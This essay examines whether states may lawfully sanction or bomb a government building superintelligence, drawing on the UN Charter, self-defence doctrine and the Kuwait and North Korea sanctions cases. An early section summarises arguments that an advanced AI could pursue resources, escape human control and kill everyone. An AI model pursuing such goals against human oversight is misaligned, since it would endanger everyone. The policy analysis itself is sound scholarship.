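# Force and sanctions against a state that endangers humanity's future

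## The law on force and sanctions, and the danger in question

International law treats each state as sovereign, meaning that it has supreme authority within its own territory and is legally independent of every other state. The rule of non-intervention follows from sovereignty and forbids a state to coerce another in matters that the other is free to decide for itself. Governments have long argued over exceptions, mostly in response to invasions, the spread of nuclear weapons, or atrocities that a government commits against its own people. A newer argument concerns conduct that stays wholly inside one country but might still cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. An endangering state is one whose conduct creates a serious risk of such a catastrophe, even if it uses no force abroad. Other states can respond with armed force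 or with sanctions, which are economic or diplomatic restrictions meant to change a state's conduct or limit its means.

Suppose a government sets out to build a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The data centers are on its own territory, its own engineers run them, and no treaty forbids the work. The government threatens nobody and hopes to cure diseases and grow rich. Scientists in other countries conclude that nobody could control the finished system and that it might kill everyone on Earth. Their governments ask the builder to stop, and it refuses. The question is whether those governments may then cut off its trade and, if that fails, bomb the data centers.

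The case is hard because the harm would be total, its probability is disputed, the victims would include people not yet born, and no border has been crossed. A court can order an aggressor to pay for what it destroyed in an ordinary war, but after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or be paid, so any remedy has to come while the harm is still only a prediction.

Forecasts differ, but even a low one can imply many expected deaths. If the builder's scientists put the chance of extinction at one in 10,000 and critics put it at one in ten, the expected deaths among about eight billion people (the chance multiplied by the lives at stake) are 800,000 and 800 million respectively. Even the lower figure equals the toll of a large war, so a low estimate does not settle the argument. But an accuser could misuse the same arithmetic, because almost any allegation of extinction risk produces a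 large number, however weak the evidence. The chance that a war against a nuclear-armed builder would itself cause a catastrophe also counts against using force.

Extinction would also mean that later generations never live. Philosophers disagree about whether that wrongs anybody, but anyone who counts those lives in full will put the loss at far more than eight billion lives. Existing states bring claims and cast votes, and no government represents the unborn. Finally, the law on force developed to deal with invasions. Its categories of attacker and victim do not fit well when a government endangers its own population as much as everyone else's.

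### Whether superintelligence is such a danger

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California make the starkest case that advanced AI endangers humanity's future. Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this process gives no assurance about what a much more powerful system would pursue, that most goals are easier to reach with more resources and without human interference, and that people would lose a contest with something far more capable than themselves. If they are right, such a system would be dangerous whatever its builder's intentions or nationality.

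Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they think audits, monitoring and other familiar engineering controls can keep it under human control. They also fear that drastic efforts to confine the technology to a few owners would concentrate power and leave societies more fragile. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that some experts thought a loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but grave enough to deserve attention. No safe experiment can settle the matter, because the decisive test would be to build the potentially dangerous system. A government that proposes coercion therefore has to act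 on a risk that some experts consider likely and others implausible.

### The Charter and the Security Council

Under Article 2(1) of the United Nations Charter of 1945, all members are sovereign equals, so the smallest state has the same legal standing as the largest. Article 2(4) forbids members to use or threaten force against another state's territory or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Bombing the computing halls, or issuing an ultimatum that threatens to bomb them, would breach this rule unless an exception applied.

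Article 2(7) of the UN Charter restrains the United Nations itself, although people often cite it as a ban on meddling between states. It says that nothing in the Charter authorises the organisation to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", but it makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. A state that endangers humanity's future therefore could not resist a binding order of the Security Council on the ground that its laboratories are a domestic matter.

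Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter sets out the procedure for such an order. Under Article 39 the Council first determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order measures without armed force under Article 41, including a complete or partial break in economic relations, transport and communications. Article 42 allows it to use air, sea or land forces if it considers that such measures "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate", so it need not try sanctions before it turns to force. Members agree in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions. Article 43 provides for agreements by which states would make troops available to the Council, but states never concluded any, and the Council has instead authorised willing governments to act. That is the main form of collective authorisation, the approval of coercion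 by a body entitled to speak for many states.

Article 39 provides the broadest legal basis for acting against the builder in the desert. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council does not have to find that the state has broken any rule. The Council may act on the prospect of a conflict, and a programme that others believe could kill them is likely to cause one. This is one reply to the objection that "international peace and security" refers to conflict between states, and that a laboratory accident, however terrible, is not a conflict. The reply is awkward, though, because governments that threaten to bomb the halls would be creating part of the threat on which the Council relies.

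The greater obstacle is the vote. Under Article 27(3), a decision of this kind needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, including the concurring votes of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia (which holds the former Soviet seat), the United Kingdom and the United States. In practice, a permanent member can abstain without blocking a decision, but its vote against is a veto. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not when it votes on measures under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto measures against itself or a friendly state.

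The General Assembly offers no real way around a Security Council veto. It can discuss and recommend, but Article 11 requires it to refer any question on which action is necessary to the Council, and it can suspend or expel a member only on the Council's recommendation. The United States and China, home to the leading AI companies, both hold vetoes, so the Charter's procedures for collective coercion cannot legally be used against either country without its consent.

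### Self-defence, and force before an attack

The Charter allows a state to use force without the Council's approval only in self-defence. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace. A state using this right must report its actions to the Council immediately.

The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' principal court, considered what counts as an armed attack in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). In the early 1980s the United States had armed and trained the contras, rebels against Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, and had mined Nicaraguan ports. It claimed to be defending El Salvador, whose rebels were receiving help from Nicaragua. The Court confined "armed attack" to the gravest uses of force. Sending regular troops across a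 border qualifies, as does sending armed bands on a comparable scale, but supplying rebels with weapons does not. An ally may use force to defend the victim only if the victim declares that it has been attacked and asks for assistance, and any response must be necessary and proportionate. Building a computing hall in a desert falls far short of an armed attack, since the builder is not directing anything at anyone, and even sending weapons across El Salvador's border to rebels did not qualify.

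Whether a state must wait to be attacked before using force is an older question. On 29 December 1837 a British force from Upper Canada crossed to the American side of the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that had been supplying rebels against British rule. The Naval Marine Archive's *The case of Alexander McLeod* traces the correspondence that followed. John Forsyth, the American secretary of state, demanded an explanation of the "outrage". Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington, replied that the vessel was piratical and that self-defence had made the act necessary. The dispute revived when New York arrested McLeod, a Canadian, over the raid. In 1841 Forsyth's successor, Daniel Webster, wrote that Britain would have to show that its need for self-defence was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that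 its forces had done nothing excessive. Under the *Caroline* test, which lawyers drew from Webster's letter, a state may strike first only when an attack is imminent and nothing short of force will stop it.

The test's place in current law is debatable. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that customary law (practice that states follow because they accept it as binding) has permitted a strike against an "imminent" attack. The Los Angeles Times, in *U.N. Addresses Global Security Issues*, went further, describing the United Nations as accepting such strikes. The judges in the Nicaragua case expressed no view on the issue because neither party had raised it, and the UN Charter's phrase "if an armed attack occurs" still favours the view that a state must wait until it is attacked before using force.

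Pre-emptive force is used against an attack believed to be imminent. Preventive force is used against a danger that is neither present nor imminent, and its legal standing is much weaker. The Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, says the two differ partly in what can be proved. A state that pre-empts must show that the attack was real and close, and later events may reveal that there was none. Preventive force concerns threats "just over the horizon", so the size of the threat is in question as well as its timing, and later events are less likely to settle either. If a state bombs a half-built superintelligence, nobody will ever learn whether it would have killed anyone, so the state's claim to have saved the world would be hard to disprove.

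After the divisions of 2003, the United Nations faced a demand to relax the rule. Secretary-General Kofi Annan told the General Assembly that September that he would convene a panel of eminent figures, and the United Nations published the panel's report as *Follow-up to the outcome of the Millennium Summit* (2004). The panel did not redefine self-defence to explicitly include pre-emptive action, as Washington had hoped it would. The Los Angeles Times reported that it did urge the Security Council to consider early action against "urgent but non-imminent" threats, such as terrorist groups seeking weapons of mass destruction. In effect, the panel left decisions on preventive force to the Council, where any permanent member can veto them.

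An attack on the desert halls before the system is complete would be preventive on any ordinary reading. A defender of the attack can reply that imminence is the wrong measure. Webster's test depends on a danger becoming visible before it becomes unstoppable, but bombing might no longer stop a superintelligence by the time its hostility was plain. On this view, the relevant moment is the last one at which action could still work. The argument is serious, but it gives every government a reason to strike early against whatever it fears most, since the last good chance to stop a rival's programme usually comes well before anyone can prove what the programme will do.

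### Coercion short of war

Pressure without armed force falls under the rule of non-intervention. The International Court of Justice acknowledged that the UN Charter does not spell out this rule for relations between states, and based it on customary law instead. Under the Court's test, a prohibited intervention must bear on a matter that sovereignty leaves each state free to decide, such as its political and economic system or its foreign policy, and must use coercion to affect that choice. The Court treated coercion as the essence of the wrong. US support for the contras met both conditions because the United States meant to force changes in Nicaragua's policies by helping an armed movement that sought to overthrow the Nicaraguan government.

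The United States had also complained that Nicaragua was building up an excessive army. The judges replied that no rule limits a sovereign state's armaments except those it has accepted "by treaty or otherwise", and that this holds for all states. A state building superintelligence could cite this passage with some effect, arguing that if a state may amass weapons its neighbours fear, it hardly needs their permission to build a machine it believes to be useful. The best answer is in the same judgment, which says that a state's domestic policy is its own affair provided that it violates no international obligation, and that states can bind themselves by agreement even on matters as internal as elections. A treaty against building superintelligence would thus remove the freedom to build it from the states that joined, but would not bind those that stayed out.

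The Court said that customary law may change if a state claims a new right to intervene and other states come to share the claim in principle. American officials had at times justified interventions by citing another country's ideology or level of armaments, but they had offered these as reasons of policy, not law, so the rule stood. The Court also recalled the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, in which Britain had claimed a right to enter Albanian waters to secure evidence of mine-laying. The Court had warned then that a right of intervention would by its nature be "reserved for the most powerful States". Anyone who proposes a new exception for existential danger has to answer that objection. A more radical approach makes sovereignty itself conditional on a state's conduct. Governments debated this approach after Kosovo and later invoked it over Libya.

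The law restricts economic pressure much less than force. Besides arming the contras, the United States had stopped aid to Nicaragua in April 1981, cut its sugar quota by 90 per cent and, on 1 May 1985, imposed a trade embargo. Nicaragua argued that these economic measures together amounted to unlawful intervention. The Court disagreed, observing that a state need not continue trade relations longer than it sees fit unless a treaty or another specific obligation requires it. The two countries had signed a treaty of friendship and commerce in 1956, and the Court found the embargo incompatible with it. Not every state accepts such a permissive view of economic pressure. In 1972 the Organization of American States reaffirmed a duty to refrain from economic measures that coerce another state in order to obtain advantages from it. The Court quoted that resolution but still found no breach of customary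 law in the American measures.

Retorsion is conduct that is unfriendly but breaks no obligation. The International Law Commission (2001), the United Nations body that codifies international law, gave as examples embargoes, limits on diplomatic contact and the withdrawal of voluntary aid. States opposed to the desert project could therefore refuse to sell it chips, electricity equipment or anything else, as long as no trade agreement obliged them to sell. They would not need to prove that the builder had done anything wrong or to obtain an order from the Council, but without that order they could not oblige other countries to join them.

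A countermeasure is a stronger tool with stricter conditions. It is an act that would ordinarily be unlawful, such as freezing a state's assets in breach of an agreement, but is permitted because the other state broke the law first. Under the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the injured state must call on the wrongdoer to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. The measure must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and it must end when the wrongdoer complies. A proportionate measure need not be identical to the breach. When France refused to let an American airline change aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast, the United States moved to suspend Air France's flights to Los Angeles, and an arbitral tribunal upheld the response.

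The builder has broken no rule, so other states cannot take countermeasures against it. That would change if it had joined a treaty, but the treaty would need careful drafting. Under the Commission's Article 14, a state that has promised to prevent an event breaches its promise only when the event occurs. Other states could therefore enforce a promise not to build the system as soon as construction began, but could enforce a promise to prevent an AI catastrophe only when it was too late. Even then, the Commission's articles deal mainly with states that are themselves injured, and the Commission called practice by other states controversial and "embryonic". Obligations owed to all states, and the plea of necessity, may provide further grounds in dangers such as epidemics.

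Countermeasures may never include force. Article 50 of the Commission's text leaves the Charter's prohibition on force intact because each state decides for itself whether it has been wronged, and strong states can press such claims far harder than weak ones. A state that acts on a mistaken claim risks incurring responsibility, and while it can release frozen assets, it cannot undo an air raid. In 1986 the International Court of Justice applied the same restriction to states helping a victim. It held that even if Nicaragua had unlawfully intervened in El Salvador, the United States had no right to respond with force on El Salvador's behalf, because Nicaragua's actions did not amount to an armed attack.

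## Kuwait, 1990–91: collective coercion after a border was crossed

On 2 August 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait, a small oil-producing neighbour, and occupied the whole country. Iraq, under President Saddam Hussein, was deeply in debt after an eight-year war with Iran. MERIP, a research group on the Middle East, describes the invasion as at least partly a desperate attempt to avoid economic collapse by pushing up oil prices and seizing new revenue. The UN Security Council responded with sanctions and then with force, much as Chapter VII of the UN Charter provides. The case is a natural starting point for arguing that states may also coerce a government that endangers humanity without invading another country.

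### Sanctions, a deadline and a war

The UN Security Council met the same day and adopted *Resolution 660* (1990) by 14 votes, with Yemen not voting. It determined that Iraq had breached international peace and security and demanded that Iraq withdraw "immediately and unconditionally" to the positions it had held on 1 August. On 6 August the Council adopted Resolution 661 by 13 votes to none, with Cuba and Yemen abstaining. It ordered all states to stop trading with Iraq and occupied Kuwait, except for medical supplies and, in humanitarian circumstances, food. It also affirmed the right of self-defence against Iraq's attack, which gave Kuwait's allies a legal basis for force before the Council authorised any. Lawyers disagree, however, about whether that right survives once the Council has acted.

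Iraq did not withdraw from Kuwait. On 29 November, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 678* (1990) gave it "one final opportunity" to comply with earlier resolutions by 15 January 1991. After that date, states cooperating with Kuwait's government could use "all necessary means" to enforce those resolutions and restore peace in the area. The Associated Press reported that every member understood the phrase to permit a military strike. Twelve members voted in favour, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained rather than cast a veto. The Council did not take command of the war it had authorised and asked only that the states concerned keep it regularly informed.

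Talks between the United States and Iraq failed on 9 January 1991 and the air campaign began on 16 January, according to a US Navy chronology published by GulfLINK (1996), an American military archive. The American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait about six weeks later.

### The dispute over waiting

Many Americans thought the embargo should be given longer. On the eve of the Council's vote, The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour reported that two former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, William Crowe and David Jones, had urged senators to give sanctions more time. In mid-October Dick Cheney, the defense secretary, had maintained that time favoured the coalition. But the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Can't Rely on Iraq Sanctions, Cheney Says* reported his later argument that a long wait would give Saddam "a long breathing space" and let him determine what happened next.

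William Webster, the director of the CIA, gave the fullest evidence when he testified to a House committee on 5 December. CASI (2000), a British group that campaigned against the sanctions, later published the transcript. Webster said the embargo had stopped more than 90 per cent of Iraq's imports and exports and was costing the country about $1.5 billion a month in foreign exchange. A 50-kilogram bag of sugar that cost $32 in August cost $580 in November. The government had cut civilian rations twice while raising those of soldiers and their families. Webster expected that by the following spring or summer only energy-related and some military industries would still be running.

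Yet Webster saw no sign that any of this was changing Saddam's mind about Kuwait. Iraqis had lived through worse in the war with Iran, when casualties reached 2.3 per cent of the population without a significant public disturbance, and the security services made open opposition unlikely. Iraq's forces could stay near their current readiness for as long as nine months if they did not have to fight. He concluded that nobody could be sure hardship would change Saddam's policy or threaten his rule.

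Supporters of sanctions read the same figures differently. Senator Sam Nunn, quoted in the Los Angeles Times's January report *Iraq Embargo Debated*, took the CIA's data as good news. The newspaper also interviewed Gary Hufbauer, an economist whose team had studied 115 earlier embargoes and found none so effective at strangling an economy. His team estimated that Iraq's economy could shrink by as much as half. The embargoes that had achieved their political aims had cost their targets only 2 or 3 per cent on average. A speaker in the Congressional Record (1991) reasoned that a loss some twenty times greater would surely help Iraq's leaders decide.

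That inference was weak because governments that gave in after losing 2 or 3 per cent of their income may have cared little about the policy in dispute, whereas Saddam had staked his position on Kuwait. He could also pass the losses on to civilians, as the ration cuts showed. But Webster's evidence did not prove that sanctions had failed, since they had been in place for only four months when he testified and he expected their effects to deepen.

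People also disagreed about what the embargo was for. According to Patrick Clawson, who later studied the sanctions, some hoped to force a quick withdrawal by wrecking Iraq's economy, while others wanted to warn Iraq that the world would eventually expel it, or to weaken its defences. An embargo could weaken Iraq's defences without forcing a quick withdrawal. The military build-up also limited how long the coalition could wait. The Washington Institute, an American policy organisation, pointed out that the United States lacked the reserves to rotate the 400,000 troops it was sending, so some would have to come home by summer and Saddam would appear to have outlasted them. It also read Resolution 678 as a finding that sanctions alone could not free Kuwait. The resolution's text supports a narrower reading, since the Council noted Iraq's refusal to comply but made no explicit finding that sanctions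 were inadequate.

On 12 January the US Senate voted 53 to 46 against a resolution to continue relying on sanctions, according to Voteview's congressional voting record, *102nd Congress > Senate > Vote 1* (1991). It then voted 52 to 47 to authorise force, according to Voteview's record of the second vote (1991). The House also authorised force, by 250 to 183, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. Because the war intervened, nobody can know whether another six months of embargo would have freed Kuwait. Kuwaitis would have suffered much of the harm from waiting. The day before the Security Council authorised force, it had condemned Iraq's attempts to change Kuwait's population and destroy its civil records, and had put a copy of the population register in the Secretary-General's care.

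### The terms of the ceasefire

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687*, of 3 April 1991, went far beyond restoring the border. Iraq had to let its chemical and biological weapons, and all its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, be destroyed or removed under international supervision. It also had to renounce nuclear weapons and hand over any material that could be used to make them. Iraq had fifteen days to declare what it held and where. Inspectors could then visit the declared sites and any others they chose, and the Council asked for plans to monitor Iraq's future compliance.

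The formal ceasefire began when Iraq notified the Council that it accepted these terms, which it did within days. But the Council would lift its ban on buying Iraqi goods, above all oil, only after it had approved a fund to compensate the invasion's victims and agreed that Iraq had completed every disarmament step.

The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that twelve members voted for the resolution, Cuba voted against it, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained. Iraq's ambassador complained that it "infringes on the sovereignty of my country". The complaint had some basis, since the Nicaragua judgment had left states free to arm except where they had accepted limits. Iraq had joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but the Council also prohibited its biological weapons, although Iraq had signed the convention against them without ratifying it, and its missiles, which no treaty limited.

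The disarmament terms imposed on Iraq may be the most useful part of this precedent for acting against a state that endangers humanity's future, because the Security Council restricted what a government could build on its own soil. But the Council did so after a war that Iraq had started, and it cited Iraq's earlier use of chemical weapons, its unprovoked missile attacks and reports that it had sought nuclear materials in breach of its treaty obligations. Although Iraq had been defeated, enforcement of the terms dragged on until the United States and Britain invoked them to defend the 2003 invasion.

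### What the sanctions did to civilians

Iraq had imported roughly 70 per cent of its food, and the embargo took away most of the oil income that paid for it. The government rationed food from the start. Bombing then damaged water, electricity and sewage systems, so the effects of sanctions are hard to separate from those of the war. In 1995 the Security Council offered to let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine, but negotiations with Baghdad were slow, and supplies improved greatly only from about March 1998.

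For years the best-known measure of the damage was the death rate among children under five. *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) traces how the figures rose and fell. A survey in late 1991 put the rate at 43 deaths per 1,000 births before 1991 and 128 in the first eight months of 1991. In 1995 two researchers suggested that sanctions had killed 567,000 children, based on a small survey in Baghdad conducted with Iraqi government field staff. Interviewers later went back to the same women and could not confirm many of the deaths, but the retraction drew little notice.

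Unicef, the UN children's agency, ran a far larger survey in 1999, covering 24,000 households in the centre and south, where the Iraqi government again supplied the interviewers. Researchers calculated from the results that the child death rate there had risen from 56 per 1,000 in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. Unicef's director said that 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. People later repeated this figure as a count of children killed by sanctions, although it came from a comparison with that hypothetical trend.

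After Saddam's fall, other teams asked Iraqi women for their full birth histories in 2004, 2006 and 2011. All three surveys put the rate at around 40 per 1,000 in the late 1990s and found a slight increase between 1990 and 1991 but no lasting surge. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that Saddam's government rigged the 1999 data, either during the interviews or when clerks entered the answers, to get the sanctions lifted. The evidence against a surge is stronger than the evidence about how the false figures arose. The organisers of the 2004 survey suspected that mothers were leaving out deaths and interviewed every household again, but the rate remained low, and the two later surveys found similar rates.

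Even with this correction, the sanctions probably did harm. The economist Michael Spagat (2010) had also disputed the claim of 500,000 deaths, but in a published exchange with a critic, Emersberger, he agreed that child mortality in Iraq had declined slowly over several decades and thought that sanctions and the wars had probably contributed to the slow pace. Anyone who weighs an embargo against a distant catastrophe has to count the deprivation it causes in the meantime, and the government under embargo may control the records needed to do so.

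### From invasion to endangerment

The argument that extends the case of Kuwait to an endangering state has two premises and a conclusion:

1. States may jointly use force to repel an invader because it imposes grave harm on people who have not consented to it.
2. A state that exposes everyone to a serious risk of death also imposes grave harm on people who have not consented, although it moves no troops.
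3. Therefore states may jointly use force to resist that state too.

The argument works only if sufficiently grave harm, imposed without consent, is enough by itself to justify force. Invaders also seize land and end a people's self-government, as Iraq did when it annexed Kuwait. If those wrongs are an essential part of what justifies repelling invaders, the argument fails, because a state that builds a superintelligence in its own desert has not taken anyone's territory.

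The philosopher Cécile Fabre offers some support for that reading in *Military Intervention in Interstate Armed Conflicts*, where she asks why countries that have not been attacked may fight at all. One answer is that aggression breaks a rule that all states endorse, but Fabre argues that defending a rule for its own sake cannot justify killing people. Another is that wars spread, but some do not, and she doubts that Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982 threatened the wider world. Outsiders therefore need to point to harms. In her account, a conflict becomes a global crisis when it could, for example, kill hundreds of thousands of people or drastically lower living standards for millions. A credible risk of extinction would meet that description more easily than most invasions do, although Fabre confines her argument to wars between states.

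Fabre's main claim is that deterring threats to international peace can be a just cause for a third party. Suppose a strong state raids a weak neighbour and masses troops on the border, and a full invasion would destabilise the region with severe effects elsewhere. An outsider may use limited force to show that it would respond to an invasion with greater force, provided the limited force is necessary, proportionate and likely to work. Fabre sees no moral difference between physically blocking the invasion and deterring it by threatening greater force. She notes that deterrence seems to have been an important reason why the Security Council authorised force over Kuwait, and over Korea in 1950.

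Using extra force against one aggressor to frighten others is harder to defend, because it may treat people merely as tools for preventing someone else's crime. Fabre accepts it when the first aggressor shares responsibility for later aggression, for instance because it could foresee that its success would embolden others. By the same reasoning, bombing one superintelligence project as a warning to the rest might be defensible if that project was knowingly driving a race, but not if the other builders would have gone ahead anyway.

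Fabre does not argue for the hardest step, which is that force may be used against a harm that has not yet materialised. She assumes it, and the aggressor in her examples has already attacked someone. She also finds that deterrent force works best against weak states, which threaten world peace least, and worst against nuclear powers, which can threaten it most. She thinks that staying out militarily may be right when the danger is gravest. Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, whereas the United States and China have many.

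### Trail Smelter and the second premise

The second premise draws on an older rule about harm that crosses borders. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged crops and timber in Washington State. Canada and the United States sent the dispute to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the case is serious and the injury is "established by clear and convincing evidence". Canada had to pay compensation, and the smelter had to operate under strict controls.

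So a factory's location does not make its effects abroad a domestic matter. The Trail case concerned damage that fumes had already done, but the International Law Commission extended the principle to risk in its 2001 draft articles on preventing transboundary harm. These apply to hazardous activities whose physical effects might cause significant harm abroad, expressly including those with a low probability of disastrous harm. The state where the activity takes place must assess the risk and notify and consult the countries that might be harmed.

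Governments have not turned the draft articles into a treaty, and lawyers debate how much of the draft is binding custom. If the duty to take precautions binds the desert builder, its refusal to assess or discuss the danger could breach that duty before any disaster occurs. Other states might then have grounds for countermeasures, though not for force. Under the draft articles, the state may even proceed if consultations fail, so long as it takes the others' interests into account. Trail Smelter thus helps to show that imposing a deadly risk on foreigners can wrong them, but justifying bombing requires a further argument.

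### How far the analogy holds

Iraqi troops had already taken Kuwait when the Council met, whereas the builder has not hurt anyone. Yet police may stop a man who is firing at random into a crowd before he hits somebody, even if each shot will probably miss. This analogy supports using force against large risks, but it could also justify too much. Every nuclear-armed state exposes the world to some chance of mass death, and hardly anyone thinks that others may therefore attack it, probably because an attack would make nuclear war more likely. A proposal to bomb a builder has to be judged in the same way, since force may worsen even a risk large enough to justify resistance in principle.

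The facts about superintelligence are also far more open to dispute. The Council needed no expert to establish that Iraq's army was in Kuwait, while specialists disagree about whether superintelligence would be dangerous at all. A defender of coercion could point to the contested forecast the Council relied on in 1990, when it judged whether Iraq would leave without a war, but that forecast concerned how to end a wrong that everyone could see. A better reply is that independent assessors can examine the risk itself, for instance by asking whether the builder has any tested method of controlling the system. Fabre proposes a separate international body, with state delegations, UN agencies and human rights organisations, to judge calls for force. States would have to answer afterwards for intervening or for blocking intervention. She worries that governments will invent a crisis to excuse a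 war, or deny a real one to avoid the burden of acting, and she is pessimistic that powerful states would accept such scrutiny. Independent review can also miss errors, as it did when a panel examined the 1999 survey of Iraqi mortality and found nothing wrong.

Saddam meant to take Kuwait, but the builder hopes to cure diseases. Good intentions do not make a danger less deadly, though. The smelter's owners did not mean to ruin American farms either. A government that has heard the evidence and carries on is at least gambling with other people's lives. Still, intent affects which remedy makes sense. Saddam could gain from an invasion that ruined Kuwaitis, while the builder's leaders would die with everyone else if their critics were right. Proof of the danger might therefore persuade them to stop, and force is harder to call necessary as long as persuasion has a real chance.

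Kuwait had a government in exile that could ask for help, and Resolution 678 authorised force only by states cooperating with it. An extinction risk has no single victim who could make such a request. States that object to the system could argue persuasively that they need no request because they would be defending their own people. But other states may want the medicines and wealth the builder promises and be willing to accept the risk, and their citizens would be in danger either way. Attacking the builder would override these states' choice, just as building the system would override the objectors' choice. A vote among states would be the nearest available substitute for the consent of everyone at risk, so collective authorisation would serve a purpose here beyond the one it served over Kuwait.

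Finally, the coalition could tell when it had won, because Resolution 660 required Iraq's army to go back behind the border. Bombing a data centre provides no such clear end point, since the engineers keep their knowledge and can build again elsewhere. The inspections under Resolution 687 offer a partial answer. They covered both declared and undeclared sites, with monitoring to continue after the equipment was gone, but the Council obtained them only from a government that had just lost a war. The strongest reply is that extinction, unlike the seven-month occupation of Kuwait, could not be reversed. That is a reason to act earlier than the Council did in 1990, when it had time to try sanctions for nearly four months before authorising force.

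## North Korea: sanctions on a state built for self-reliance

The Security Council tried sanctions on Iraq for only a few months before it authorised force. It has kept them on North Korea for twenty years, during which the country has gone from one weak nuclear test to an arsenal. North Korea is closer than the Kuwait case to a state that endangers humanity's future, because the Council was responding to weapons that a government was building at home rather than to an invasion. Those weapons could kill millions of people, but they would threaten humanity's survival only if their use drew larger nuclear powers into a war. North Korea is therefore more useful as a test of sanctions than as an example of existential danger. It is a hard test because Kim Il Sung, who founded the state in 1948, made self-reliance (*juche*) its official doctrine, and his son and grandson have ruled in its name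 ever since.

### Ten resolutions and six nuclear tests

In January 2003 North Korea announced it was leaving the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. It tested its first device on 9 October 2006, and five days later the Council adopted Resolution 1718. The Council found a threat to the peace, demanded that North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, and imposed sanctions under Article 41 of the Charter. It adopted further resolutions in response to later tests and several missile launches. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, has summarised these resolutions.

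| North Korean action | Council's response | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear test, 9 October 2006 | Resolution 1718, 14 October 2006 | Ban on heavy weapons, nuclear and missile parts, luxury goods |
| Second test, 25 May 2009 | Resolution 1874, 12 June 2009 | Ban on all arms exports; a Panel of Experts to investigate breaches |
| Satellite launch, 12 December 2012 | Resolution 2087, 22 January 2013 | Clearer right to seize and destroy suspect cargo |
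| Third test, 12 February 2013 | Resolution 2094, 7 March 2013 | Limits on banking and cash transfers |
| Fourth test, 6 January 2016 | Resolution 2270, 2 March 2016 | Inspection of all cargo; first limits on mineral exports |
| Fifth test, 9 September 2016 | Resolution 2321, 30 November 2016 | Cap on coal exports |
| Long-range missile tests, July 2017 | Resolution 2371, 5 August 2017 | Ban on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
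| Sixth test, 3 September 2017 | Resolution 2375, 11 September 2017 | First caps on oil; ban on textile exports |
| Long-range missile test, 29 November 2017 | Resolution 2397, 22 December 2017 | Tighter oil caps; workers abroad to return by the end of 2019 |

Another resolution, in June 2017, only added names to the list of targets. All ten passed unanimously, so China and Russia voted for every one.

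For ten years the Council aimed mainly at weapons, their parts and luxuries for the ruling family. In 2016 it turned to the economy as a whole, including coal, which was North Korea's largest source of foreign revenue, according to the law firm Steptoe. In September 2017 the Council limited refined oil products to 2 million barrels a year, the United Nations reported. Three months later it cut that limit to 500,000 barrels, according to the US Mission to the United Nations' *UN Security Council Resolution 2397 on North Korea* (2017). But it allowed another 4 million barrels of crude oil, which was close to most estimates of what China already supplied. Steptoe observed that the September resolution stopped short of steps likely to cause a crisis in Korea.

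KOTRA, South Korea's trade agency, estimates North Korea's trade from its partners' records. By its estimates, total trade fell from about $6.5 billion in 2016 to $2.8 billion in 2018. Exports fell by more than 90 per cent, from $2.8 billion to about $240 million, while imports fell only from $3.7 billion to $2.6 billion. South Korea's central bank estimated that North Korea's economy shrank by 3.5 per cent in 2017 and 4.1 per cent in 2018.

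So the sanctions hurt, and Kim Jong Un, the founder's grandson, wanted them gone. When he met President Trump in Hanoi in February 2019, he offered to dismantle Yongbyon, his main nuclear site, if the United States agreed to lift the main economic sanctions of 2016 and 2017. Trump refused, since North Korea would have kept its finished weapons and its other sites. The sanctions had led Kim to make an offer, but it fell short of the disarmament the Council demanded.

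### Enforcement and the arsenal since 2024

Many governments never showed much interest in enforcing the sanctions. Security Council Report's *DPRK Sanctions Fact Sheet* counted 110 states that had reported to the Council on how they were applying Resolution 2270, but only 60 for Resolution 2397. A state can apply sanctions without filing a report, so the figures are only a rough sign of effort.

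In March 2024 Russia vetoed the yearly renewal of the Panel of Experts, while China abstained, and the Panel disbanded in April. Tulsa Today's *North Korea Slave Labor Trade* (2026) includes a later statement by eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, urging the Council to restore the Panel. The sanctions remain in force because they have no expiry date. Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026) reproduces a notice of a change to the list on 13 November 2026.

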